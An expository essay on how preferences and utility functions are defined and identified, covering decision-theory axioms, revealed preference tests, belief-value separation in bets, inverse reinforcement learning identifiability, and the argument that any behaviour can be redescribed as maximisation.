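# Identifying preferences in humans, animals and non-agents, and the error of treating irrational agents as maximisers with strange preferences

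## What does decision theory mean by a preference?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they have aims and incomplete information. Its basic notion is preference, a comparison of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". If an agent's comparisons are consistent enough, an observer can summarise them in a short table of numbers and use it to predict choices the agent has not yet faced. The comparisons of people and other animals are often inconsistent. Economists, philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have all had to ask whether such agents still have preferences, and how to identify them.

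The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A and pays the dealer 10 cents to swap it for C. She then pays 10 cents to swap C for B, and another 10 cents to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the basic idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It works only if she can weigh stamps and money together, and if each swap stays worth some money to her however many she has already paid for.

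Her trades fit several accounts of what she wants. She may rank the stamps A, B, C from best to worst, in which case giving up A for C was a slip. But her trades also fit the ranking B, C, A if the last trade was the only slip, and the ranking C, A, B if the middle one was. She may like swapping and care little about the stamps. Her taste may have changed between trades. Or the question of what she wants may have no answer. An observer could also deny that she slipped at all and count every apparent slip as part of her preferences, but that habit causes serious problems of its own.

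### The terms

Preferences rank outcomes, and whether they are consistent can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. People often ask much more to sell a thing than they would have paid to buy it, a gap the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses on his blog (Schwarz, in *Posts on: Preference*). If an outcome is only what a person owns afterwards, the two prices should be equal, since selling the thing and never having bought it leave her in the same position. If an outcome includes its history, giving something up differs from never having had it, and the prices can differ without inconsistency. The stamp collector's preferences would also be consistent if "C, got in exchange for A" is a different outcome from plain C.

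A preference is an ordering of outcomes, or of lotteries over them, from worse to better for a particular agent, with ties allowed. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. An agent's choices are evidence of this ordering but may depart from it.

An agent's policy describes what she would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. The collector's policy covers what she would do if the dealer asked for a dollar, even if he never does. An agent's decision procedure turns her preference and information into action, and it includes her biases and limits. Machine-learning papers call this procedure the planner. Their counterpart of a utility function is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each state and action. A mistake is a choice that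 departs from the agent's own preference because of false belief, inattention, miscalculation or a faulty procedure.

Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a 1987 example from Schumm, in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls seem equally good to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, again seeing no other difference. If she is overlooking differences too small to notice, the cycle may come from her limited perception, and her underlying tastes may be quite ordinary. Her choices among the boxes can't distinguish this from a case in which her underlying tastes are themselves cyclic.

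### Four axioms and a theorem

The standard account of when preferences fit together descends from the work that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In its usual modern form it has four axioms, which apply to lotteries (call them L, M and N):

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may well violate this, because being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equal.
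- Transitivity: if she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she finds L at least as good as N. The stamp collector violates it. So, more innocently, does a coffee drinker with 1,000 cups in a row, each one grain of sugar sweeter than the last. She cannot taste the difference between neighbours and is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some probability p makes her indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. A person who would accept no chance of death, however tiny, in return for an extra dollar violates it.
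- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was. If she prefers L to M, she also prefers a coin toss between L and N to a coin toss between M and N. When the coin lands on N she gets the same thing either way, so that half of the gamble should not affect her choice.

The lecture notes *What Are Preferences?*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, quote Steele and Stefánsson, who explain continuity in terms of risk. If an agent's preferences satisfy continuity, the agent will risk any outcome, however bad, for even a marginal improvement, provided the chance of the bad outcome is small enough.

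If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the theorem guarantees that a utility function exists. This function assigns a number to each outcome so that a preferred lottery always has the higher expected value, which is found by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. The stamp collector has no such function, because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

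Utilities in this sense are numbers that represent preferences, not quantities of pleasure. Economists before the twentieth century largely thought that people sought pleasure and preferred X to Y because X gave more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough for this, and preference became the basic notion. The theorem likewise starts with preferences and derives utilities from them.

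Suppose a second collector satisfies the axioms and ranks the stamps A, B, C from best to worst. Her ranking alone does not settle whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. To find out, set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and offer her a choice between B for sure and a lottery ticket that pays A with some probability and otherwise C. At 90% she takes the ticket. At 50% she takes B. At 70% she does not care which she gets. The two options must then have equal expected utility:

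u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The proof of the theorem, at least for a finite number of outcomes, mostly repeats this calibration. The best and worst outcomes are the ends of the scale. Continuity guarantees that, for each outcome in between, there is some probability at which she is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with the best-or-worst lottery she finds equally good. This reduces the original lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, if she finds B as good as a 70% chance of A, then a 50% chance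 of B and otherwise C is as good as a 35% chance of A. She should therefore prefer a 40% chance of A, even though she has not yet been offered that choice.

### Identification

Data identify a preference when, together with stated assumptions, they are consistent with only one preference, ignoring changes of scale that don't affect any ranking. For the second collector, a ranking and one indifference were enough to identify her preference over the three stamps and every lottery among them. But this result depended heavily on the observer's assumptions that she satisfies the axioms, understands the odds and made no mistake at 70%.

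Changes of scale are allowed because nothing in her preferences requires the scale to run from 0 to 1. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, A has 15, B has 12 and C has 5, and the 70% ticket has an expected value of 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, the same as B. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would also preserve the order, because they change every lottery's expected value in the same way. Squaring the original utilities keeps A above B above C, but B drops to 0.49 while the ticket stays at 0.7, so the numbers no longer represent her indifference between them.

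Rescaling makes ratios such as "A is three times as good as C" meaningless, since this is true when the utilities are 15 and 5 but the ratio is undefined when they are rescaled to 1 and 0. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that most economists regard such statements as empty. The choice of scale would matter to someone who wanted to read utilities as amounts of satisfaction and compare them between people. But two functions that differ only in scale describe the same preferences for a single agent. The stamp collector's three rankings differ in more than scale, so they describe three different sets of preferences.

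### Two readings of the word

So far a preference has been an ordering with certain formal properties. Decision theorists disagree about what in the world the ordering describes.

On the behavioural reading, a preference is a summary of an agent's dispositions to choose. An agent prefers A to B if it chooses A over B, or would do so if both were on offer. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping the mental vocabulary, and his successors developed tests of whether a set of choices could come from one ordering. The term "revealed preference" comes from this tradition and means the preference an observer would ascribe by assuming that every choice was the best available to the chooser. It is unclear how many economists accept the behavioural reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most never went as far as Samuelson, but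 the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who defends the reading, calls it very popular among economists.

On the mentalist reading, a preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices. For example, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, takes a preference to be an agent's ranking of alternatives in light of everything she finds relevant.

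*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends the behavioural view of preference with an example. Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both drinks available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this: she prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted steady nerves. If he models her choices in decision theory with "coffee" and "tea" as the outcomes, her preferences are inconsistent. He has to describe the outcomes more finely, as coffee on a morning with a meeting or tea on a morning without one, and then add how much milk is left, whether she is late and so on. Thoma doubts that people have evaluations of anything so specific. Their liking for coffee and wish to stay calm explain the choice. The preference ordering in the model is better understood as a record of what she would choose,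 from which one may infer her likings. Such a record also fits choosers whose psychology is different or unknown, and researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons.

Hausman replies that behaviour is no more finely described than likings are, since all Thoma did was drink coffee one day and tea the next. This seems right about her actual choices. It is less clearly right about the choices she would make, which can be described in as much detail as one likes. But a choice that someone would make if she believed certain things were on offer starts to look like a state of mind. Thoma (2023) still holds in *Reply to Hausman* that the best explanations will cite coarser and partial evaluations.

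Dietrich and List defend the mentalist view by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them, although nobody can see one directly. Economists should likewise believe in whatever plays the role of preference in their best theories of choice, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show what this belief adds. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but when the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ordering of the apples fits both choices. He might have an elaborate preference that depends on which other apples are on offer, or he might simply like big apples and follow a rule against taking the biggest. Both accounts predict the same choices at that table, but they differ in what he would truthfully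 say if asked, and may differ in what he would do elsewhere.

The argument from electrons depends on starting from the best theory of choice. If people regularly break the axioms, a theory that gives them a complete and transitive ordering may not be the best one, and we could then believe in preferences without believing that they form such an ordering. Dietrich and List seem comfortable with this, since they also deny that a theory of choice must describe people as maximising anything.

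### Where a mistake can occur

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. A mentalist can easily say that Sam prefers avocado to wasabi and ate the wasabi by mistake. An observer who equates preference with choice has to conclude that she likes eating full spoons of wasabi, and will probably be wrong about what she chooses to eat next.

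One way to repair the behavioural reading is to have the observer describe options as the chooser sees them. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) takes this approach, accepting a limited mentalism about options. On that description, Sam chose avocado cream, which was a perfectly reasonable choice. The observer now needs to know what Sam believes, but can still treat her preference as a pattern in her choices.

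This deals with false beliefs but not with other kinds of mistake. Suppose a driver sets out for the beach on a Saturday and takes the turning to her office out of habit, though she knows where both roads go. A behaviourist could say that the choice that counts is the one she would make if she were paying attention, which is to take the beach road. But she also has a disposition to take the office road when she is inattentive. Someone has to decide which disposition is her preference, and a list of her choices, however long, does not contain the rule for deciding.

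Mentalism does not automatically allow for the driver acting against her preference either. On Hausman's account, everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through preference. Taken literally, this means that the driver preferred the office road when she turned. Hausman presents the link between preference and choice as an idealisation, so he can allow for exceptions, but their source still has to be explained. They come from the decision procedure, if it can fail to carry out the preference it works from.

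On the behavioural reading, the stamp collector has three dispositions that form no ordering, so she has no ranking that any of her trades could contradict. A mentalist can say that she really ranks the stamps A, B, C and slipped when she gave up A. But her trades would support the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B just as well, each with a different slip.

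## Can a consistent agent's preferences be read off its choices?

The stamp collector was hard to interpret because each ranking of her stamps implied that a different trade was the mistake. An agent who never makes mistakes should be easier to interpret. If she always takes the available option she likes best, each choice gives the observer a comparison between the option she took and the ones she left. The observer can then look for an ordering that fits all these comparisons. Often at least one exists, but usually other orderings fit the same choices.

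### Two weeks of shopping

Samuelson's programme began with consumers' purchases. If a consumer buys one basket when she could have afforded another, economists say the first is revealed preferred to the second. Under Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a consumer who reveals a preference for A over B never reveals one for B over A. He thought this was enough to recover a utility function from her choices. Hendrik Houthakker later added that the observer must also rule out longer cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

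Most economists now use a version called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A consumer violates it if, in a chain of baskets each revealed preferred to the next, they bought the last basket when the first was strictly cheaper. The first must be strictly cheaper because someone who buys A when B costs the same, and later does the reverse, may like them equally.

Suppose Nora and Tom each spend £10 a week on bread and cheese. In week 1 a loaf costs £1 and a piece of cheese £2, and in week 2 the prices swap. They buy the same basket in week 1 and different baskets in week 2.

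| | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 loaves, 4 cheese | 1 loaf, 8 cheese | £17 | £8 |
| Tom | 2 loaves, 4 cheese | 4 loaves, 2 cheese | £8 | £8 |

Nora passes the test. In week 2 she could have bought her old basket for £8 but chose the new one, so she prefers the new one. Her week 1 purchase doesn't contradict this, because the new basket would have cost £17 that week, which she didn't have. Tom fails because each week he passed up the other week's basket, even though it would have left him £2 for more food. If he always prefers more food to less, he must rank the week 1 basket both strictly above and strictly below the week 2 basket.

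We have to assume that Tom prefers more food because, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, without some restriction of this kind any purchases would fit a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets. As with the stamps, describing the outcomes in more detail could also make Tom consistent, for instance if he had guests in week 2 who disliked cheese.

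### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite list of prices and purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function under which every purchase was the best the consumer could afford. (Concave means that a half-and-half mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of their values.) If the list violates GARP, no strictly increasing function fits. Shopping data of this kind can therefore never refute concavity or continuity separately, because any data that fit a consumer who could always improve a basket by some small change also fit a consumer whose utility function has all three properties.

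The proof contains a recipe for the function. Each purchase gets a utility level u and a positive number λ, which works like the value of an extra pound at the time. These numbers have to satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve easily. To find the utility of any basket, take its cost at the prices of one purchase, subtract what the consumer spent on that occasion, multiply by λ and add u. Do this for every purchase and keep the smallest result. With λ = 1 in both weeks, and a constant added for neatness, Nora's function for b loaves and c pieces of cheese is

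U(b, c) = min(b + 2c, 2b + c + k)

where k can be any number from 2 to 7. In week 1 nothing she can afford scores above 10, and her basket scores 10. In week 2 nothing she can afford scores above 10 + k, and her basket scores exactly that.

The value of k affects her ranking of other baskets. If k is 2, she prefers 12 loaves to 8 pieces of cheese, by 12 to 10, but if k is 7, she prefers the cheese, by 15 to 12. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits Nora's purchases, but her purchases do not identify her preference. Seeing what she buys at other prices would narrow the range of possible preferences much more than seeing what she buys at the same prices with a growing budget. If prices stayed the same and she always spent all her money, her purchases would satisfy GARP whatever she bought.

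### How badly did Tom fail?

Choices either satisfy GARP or violate it, and a single near-tie can cause a violation. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to grade violations, the critical cost efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, one basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent on the first. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test. Lowering e discards comparisons, starting with the closest, and the index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

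Each basket Tom passed up would have cost 80% of what he spent. If e is above 0.8, both comparisons count and they contradict each other. If e is 0.8, they imply only that each basket is at least as good as the other, which is true if he is indifferent between them. Tom's index is therefore 0.8, while Nora's is 1.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the index as a measure of waste, meaning that the agent spends more than she needs to reach the utility she is aiming for. If Tom's utility is min(b + 2c, 2b + c), both his baskets score 8, and in either week he could have scored 8 for £8 by buying the other week's basket. On this account he wasted £2 out of every £10.

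The index depends only on the smallest adjustment that breaks the cycle. If one of the baskets Tom passed up had cost 99% of his spending and the other only 50%, his index would have been 0.99, because disregarding the comparison with the 99% basket is enough to remove the contradiction. Interpreting the index as a measure of waste also means assuming that Tom's preferences stayed the same. If his tastes changed between the two weeks, he may have wasted nothing. Researchers have computed the index for people and monkeys, and those scores may also reflect changing tastes rather than waste.

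### Bets on the weather

Nora knew what she was buying. When an agent doesn't know how things will turn out, her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her values, and an observer has to infer both from the same behaviour.

Suppose someone will pay the same for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow as for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. The natural conclusion is that she thinks rain 50% likely. But she may think it 80% likely and value money only a quarter as much when it rains, perhaps because she will be stuck at home with nothing to spend it on. Then the two tickets are still worth the same to her:

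0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1

Offering her more tickets doesn't show which account is right. A ticket that pays r pounds if it rains and d pounds if it stays dry is worth 0.5r + 0.5d on the first account and 0.2r + 0.2d on the other. The first figure is always 2.5 times the second, so both accounts rank every ticket the same way. We can construct a similar alternative account of any agent who maximises expected utility. We multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide all the utilities in each state by the number used for that state. This changes all the agent's expected utilities by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same.

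The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem addresses this problem by assuming that each result has the same utility in every state of the world. The theorem starts from preferences among acts, where an act assigns a result to each state. If these preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they can be represented by a single probability for each event and a utility function that is unique up to changes of scale. Without the assumption about utility, the probabilities are not unique. For the ticket buyer, Savage's method gives a 50% chance of rain because it assumes that a pound is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun.

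Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, shows how much depends on this assumption, using a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Suppose Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to find out by having him bet on the result. If she lives, £x will be worth x to him. Baccelli considers several ways in which her death might change that.

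His wife's death might make Mr Smith more cautious, so that £x would be worth only √x to him. Suppose he thinks her death 50% likely, and can bet either on it or on an event that has a 10% chance and can only happen if she lives. With a prize of £100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he seems to think her death is the less likely of the two. With a prize of £9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think it is the more likely. Savage's axioms forbid this reversal, so the decision theorist would at least notice that something had gone wrong. The axioms also forbid the preferences he would have if grief made him want less money, in which case he would rather bet on something impossible than on his wife's death.

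The cases in which Mr Smith satisfies all the axioms are more worrying. If his wife's death would devastate him so much that no sum of money mattered to him, he gains nothing from a bet on it, and Savage's method assigns it a probability of zero, although he thinks it 50% likely. If he would instead be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much, the bet on her death has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, against 0.5 for the bet on her survival. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights become one third and two thirds, so the decision theorist would tell Mrs Smith that her husband gives her a 67% chance of surviving, when he gives her 50%.

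Baccelli concludes that such preferences support only one safe inference about belief, which is that the agent gives an event some probability above zero if the stakes on it make any difference to her choices. He adds that the problem is just as serious for inferring her utilities. Theorists often assume state-independent utility because it is simpler, but he objects that observing more choices could not correct this simplification, since the rival accounts predict the same choices. Insurance economists, moreover, routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health. Which account is true matters a great deal to Mrs Smith, even though it makes no difference to predicting Mr Smith's bets.

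We can't avoid the problem by treating "£1 when it rains" and "£1 when it is dry" as different outcomes. Doing so would remove the assumption that they have equal utility, but the betting method requires offering the same prize in different states, and under this finer description no prize is available in more than one state.

Another approach is to collect other preferences as well as ordinary bets. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises a result by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, supposes that the agent also has preferences among lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. For example, we might ask the ticket buyer to choose between a coin toss that gives "rain and £1" or "dry and nothing" and one that gives "rain and nothing" or "dry and £1". She is indifferent if she values money equally in both kinds of weather, but prefers the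 second toss if she values it a quarter as much in the rain. If these preferences agree with her ordinary ones within each state, they supply the missing information about utility, and her bets then fix her probabilities over a suitable set of states.

Nobody can offer her these lotteries, because nobody can make it rain by tossing a coin, so an observer would have to rely on what she says about hypothetical cases. Baccelli argues that every complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choice in this way. If he is right, a behaviourist who counts only choices that someone could actually offer cannot separate belief from value without assuming something about one of them. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead work within Savage's framework, where they allow several probability distributions to fit the agent's choices and give an economic reason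 to select one. The observer then has a rule for selecting a distribution, but the choices alone do not determine it.

### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Computer scientists met a similar problem when they tried to infer goals from sequences of actions. They usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads to the next state with certain probabilities, and it collects a reward at every step. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes a reward worth less for each step the agent has to wait. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy.

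In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much expected discounted reward as any alternative. These conditions are linear inequalities, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them. If every action earns nothing, every policy is optimal, just as any purchases Tom made would be optimal if he were indifferent between all baskets. No further observation can rule out the all-zero reward, so the observer has to exclude it by assumption.

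Many other reward functions fit the same choices. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that a transformation called potential shaping changes the reward function but leaves the optimal policy the same. It assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

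For example, suppose a mouse has a discount factor of 0.9, and its running wheel has a potential of 10 while the rest of the cage has a potential of 0. The mouse gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for stepping onto the wheel and loses 10 for stepping off. If it steps off at the next step, the loss is worth 9 when discounted back to the moment it got on, so the two cancel. If it stays on forever, it loses 1 at every later step, and those losses also total 9 after discounting. The mouse therefore has no new reason to use the wheel or avoid it, but someone who read the new rewards literally would think it liked getting on the wheel and disliked being there.

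The 1999 paper also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation of the rewards other than potential shaping and positive linear rescaling may change which policy is optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace potential shaping back to work by Porteus in 1975, and add that the converse assumes that the transition dynamics are complete.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

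Any of these reward functions will do for copying the agent in its present surroundings, but the choice between them matters when the surroundings change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with Robert Lucas's 1976 warning to economists that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so patterns in their past behaviour may not last. A change of surroundings can also provide the evidence needed to tell the reward functions apart.

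Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only one with a reward, or square y may have a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever this adds no steps. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In their example, the agent goes to y instead once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent's discount factor is 0.8 and no other square has a reward, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x's.

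Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the environment at will can approximate an agent's reward function as closely as she likes, up to scale and an added constant, unless the reward is the same everywhere. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until she finds the best and the worst. She then measures all the other states at once against gambles between those two, as in the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Each experiment halves either the remaining candidates or the remaining range of odds, so about 30 experiments would be enough for 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a thousand.

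Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls, on 10 × 10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried more than a thousand combinations, each pairing one maze with one setting of a standard inference method. Even the best combination misestimated at least one square's reward by more than 5.

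Cao and colleagues need fewer environments because their agent's choices reveal more in each one. The agent randomises, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected discounted value and λ sets the amount of randomness. If it goes left three times as often as right, an observer who knows λ can work out that left is better by λ × ln 3. An ordinary optimal agent would go left every time, so the observer would learn only that left was better.

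Even so, one environment isn't enough. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers, but the policy gives only 30 independent ones. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can choose any value for being in each of the 10 states and still find a reward function that produces the same behaviour. She therefore can't tell how much the agent chooses an action for its immediate reward and how much for the states it leads to. If she watches the agent under two different discount factors, or in two environments whose dynamics differ enough, she can separate these motives and identify the reward up to an added constant. She can also test the agent's consistency, much as GARP tests a shopper's, because the equations have no solution if no reward function fits both policies.

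Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Observing several environments can still help if the observer limits what the reward may depend on. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues attach them to a state and an action. The mouse's bonus depends on both the state it leaves and the state it reaches. If an observer allows rewards of that kind, she can't find out whether the mouse gets the bonus by watching it in more cages, although a different discount factor might help.

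The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that contain the same two kinds of square in different layouts. A learner taught in one grid recovers a reward that works in both. A learner taught in the other, even with unlimited feedback, cannot rule out some rewards that would fail in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the learner choose the environments in which it watches demonstrations. The learner cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the ones that should reduce its uncertainty most. The paper's guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner needs has a rate that does not depend on the number of available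 environments.

Some researchers have stopped looking for a single answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the rewards consistent with a given kind of data, whereas earlier work often added assumptions until only one was left. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that how much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the application. This approach seems better for Nora too. Her two purchases are consistent with every k from 2 to 7, but they are enough to predict that she won't go back to her week 1 basket at week 2 prices.

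Even the set of reward functions that remain candidates depends on a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the earlier analyses all assume exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Some algorithms allowed for other kinds of discounting, but nobody had worked out formally which reward functions those algorithms could tell apart. If the observer doesn't know how the agent turns rewards into actions, and the agent may be irrational, many more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

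## Can any behaviour be described as maximising something?

An observer could avoid modelling irrationality by assuming that the agent never makes mistakes. No utility function over stamps would then fit the stamp collector's behaviour. But if the observer can choose what counts as an outcome, she can always find a utility function under which everything the agent did was best.

### Wrapping a program

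Suppose we write the stamp collector's policy as a program, M. Its input is the stamp she holds and the stamp the dealer offers her for 10 cents, and its output is "swap" or "keep". M swaps A for C, C for B and B for A, and otherwise keeps what it has. Four steps turn M into a maximiser:

1. Give M the input and run it, but hold back the output.
2. List every available action, which here means swapping and keeping.
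3. Assign utility 1 to the action M was about to output and 0 to the rest.
4. Take the action with the highest utility.

When the collector holds A and the dealer offers C, M outputs "swap", so swapping has utility 1, keeping has utility 0, and she swaps. She still loses her 30 cents, but she has taken the action with the highest utility every time. Her utilities don't form a cycle because they belong to actions in particular situations, so she never has to compare A with C. The same steps work for any program. If M tosses coins, we can count the results as part of its input.

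This construction comes from an argument on the forum LessWrong. Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepts that someone could in principle write an "insanely complex" utility function for a person, but doubts that it would be the most useful model. As an alternative he describes decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993. Suppose two events are equally likely. Option A gains 200 in the first and loses 200 in the second, while option B loses 500 in the first and gains 500 in the second, so both have an expected value of zero. In decision field theory, the person's attention moves between the two events. Support for A grows while she thinks about the first event, and support for B grows while she thinks about the second. She chooses an option when its support reaches a threshold. She may therefore choose A today and B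 tomorrow, even though the payoffs haven't changed. When she is short of time the threshold is lower, and she more often sticks with whatever she favoured at the start.

In a comment on Sotala's post, timtyler used the wrapper to argue that a person's utility function needn't be insanely complex, because it can be only slightly longer than the simplest model of what the person does. Wrapping decision field theory, for example, would add only a few lines.

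Others objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not to decisions. timtyler answered that an agent controls only its actions and physics determines what follows, so a number assigned to an action is also a number for its outcome. This works as a way of assigning numbers, but it loses one of the main uses of a utility function. A friend who knew Nora's utility function for bread and cheese could shop for her in a town with different prices, and might do it better than she would if he was better at arithmetic. However clever he was, a friend who had the collector's wrapped function could only repeat the collector's trades and lose the 30 cents for her.

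Another commenter complained that the wrapper "enables no predictions", because we have to know which action the agent will take before we can work out its utility. This is not quite accurate, because the wrapped program contains a working copy of M and so predicts everything M predicts, including trades the collector has not yet faced. But M would make the same predictions without the last three steps. An observer with only a list of past trades can assign a 1 to each of them and still know nothing about the next one.

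Another worry raised in the thread was that atoms would count as agents that want to follow Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles, and that do so perfectly. This didn't trouble timtyler, who mentioned that physicists already describe particles as optimising something when they use the principle of least action. But physicists can calculate the action of paths that no particle takes, and they use this to predict which path a particle will take. The wrapper can't be used to predict M's path in this way, because it can only score a path after M has picked it.

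Sotala asked for a case in which wrapping a model would be useful. timtyler said that a common format lets us compare different kinds of agent, such as a human and a machine. But the format seems to add little to the comparison, because every wrapped agent assigns 1 to what it does and 0 to everything else. Any interesting difference between two agents lies in the programs inside the wrappers.

A different defence of utility functions in the same thread is more convincing. Economists often assume that people have fairly simple utility functions and maximise them reasonably well. From this they predict, for instance, that people will buy less of something when its price rises. People's behaviour could prove this prediction wrong, because the economists decided in advance that the utility function would depend on goods and money, and didn't change it afterwards to fit whatever people did.

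### Redescribing the outcomes

Philosophers have reached much the same result without programs, by describing outcomes in more detail. Their standard example is Sen's dinner guest, who won't take the biggest apple. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version in which the host offers two pieces of fruit and eats the one that is left. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and the orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, he politely takes the small one. He therefore seems to prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one.

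The orange makes the guest's choices form a cycle. If the host had offered slices of one cake, two at a time, a guest who always declined the larger slice would look like someone who simply prefers small slices. An observer who knows about manners can remove the cycle by treating taking the big apple as two different outcomes, since it is rude when it leaves the host the small apple but not when it leaves the orange. The guest can then rank the rude outcome below the small apple and the other above the orange.

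Few people would object to this, but it's hard to know where to stop. John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. If we count that as a separate outcome, his preferences are consistent:

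home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering)

Any other cycle would disappear in the same way, so transitivity would no longer exclude anything. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

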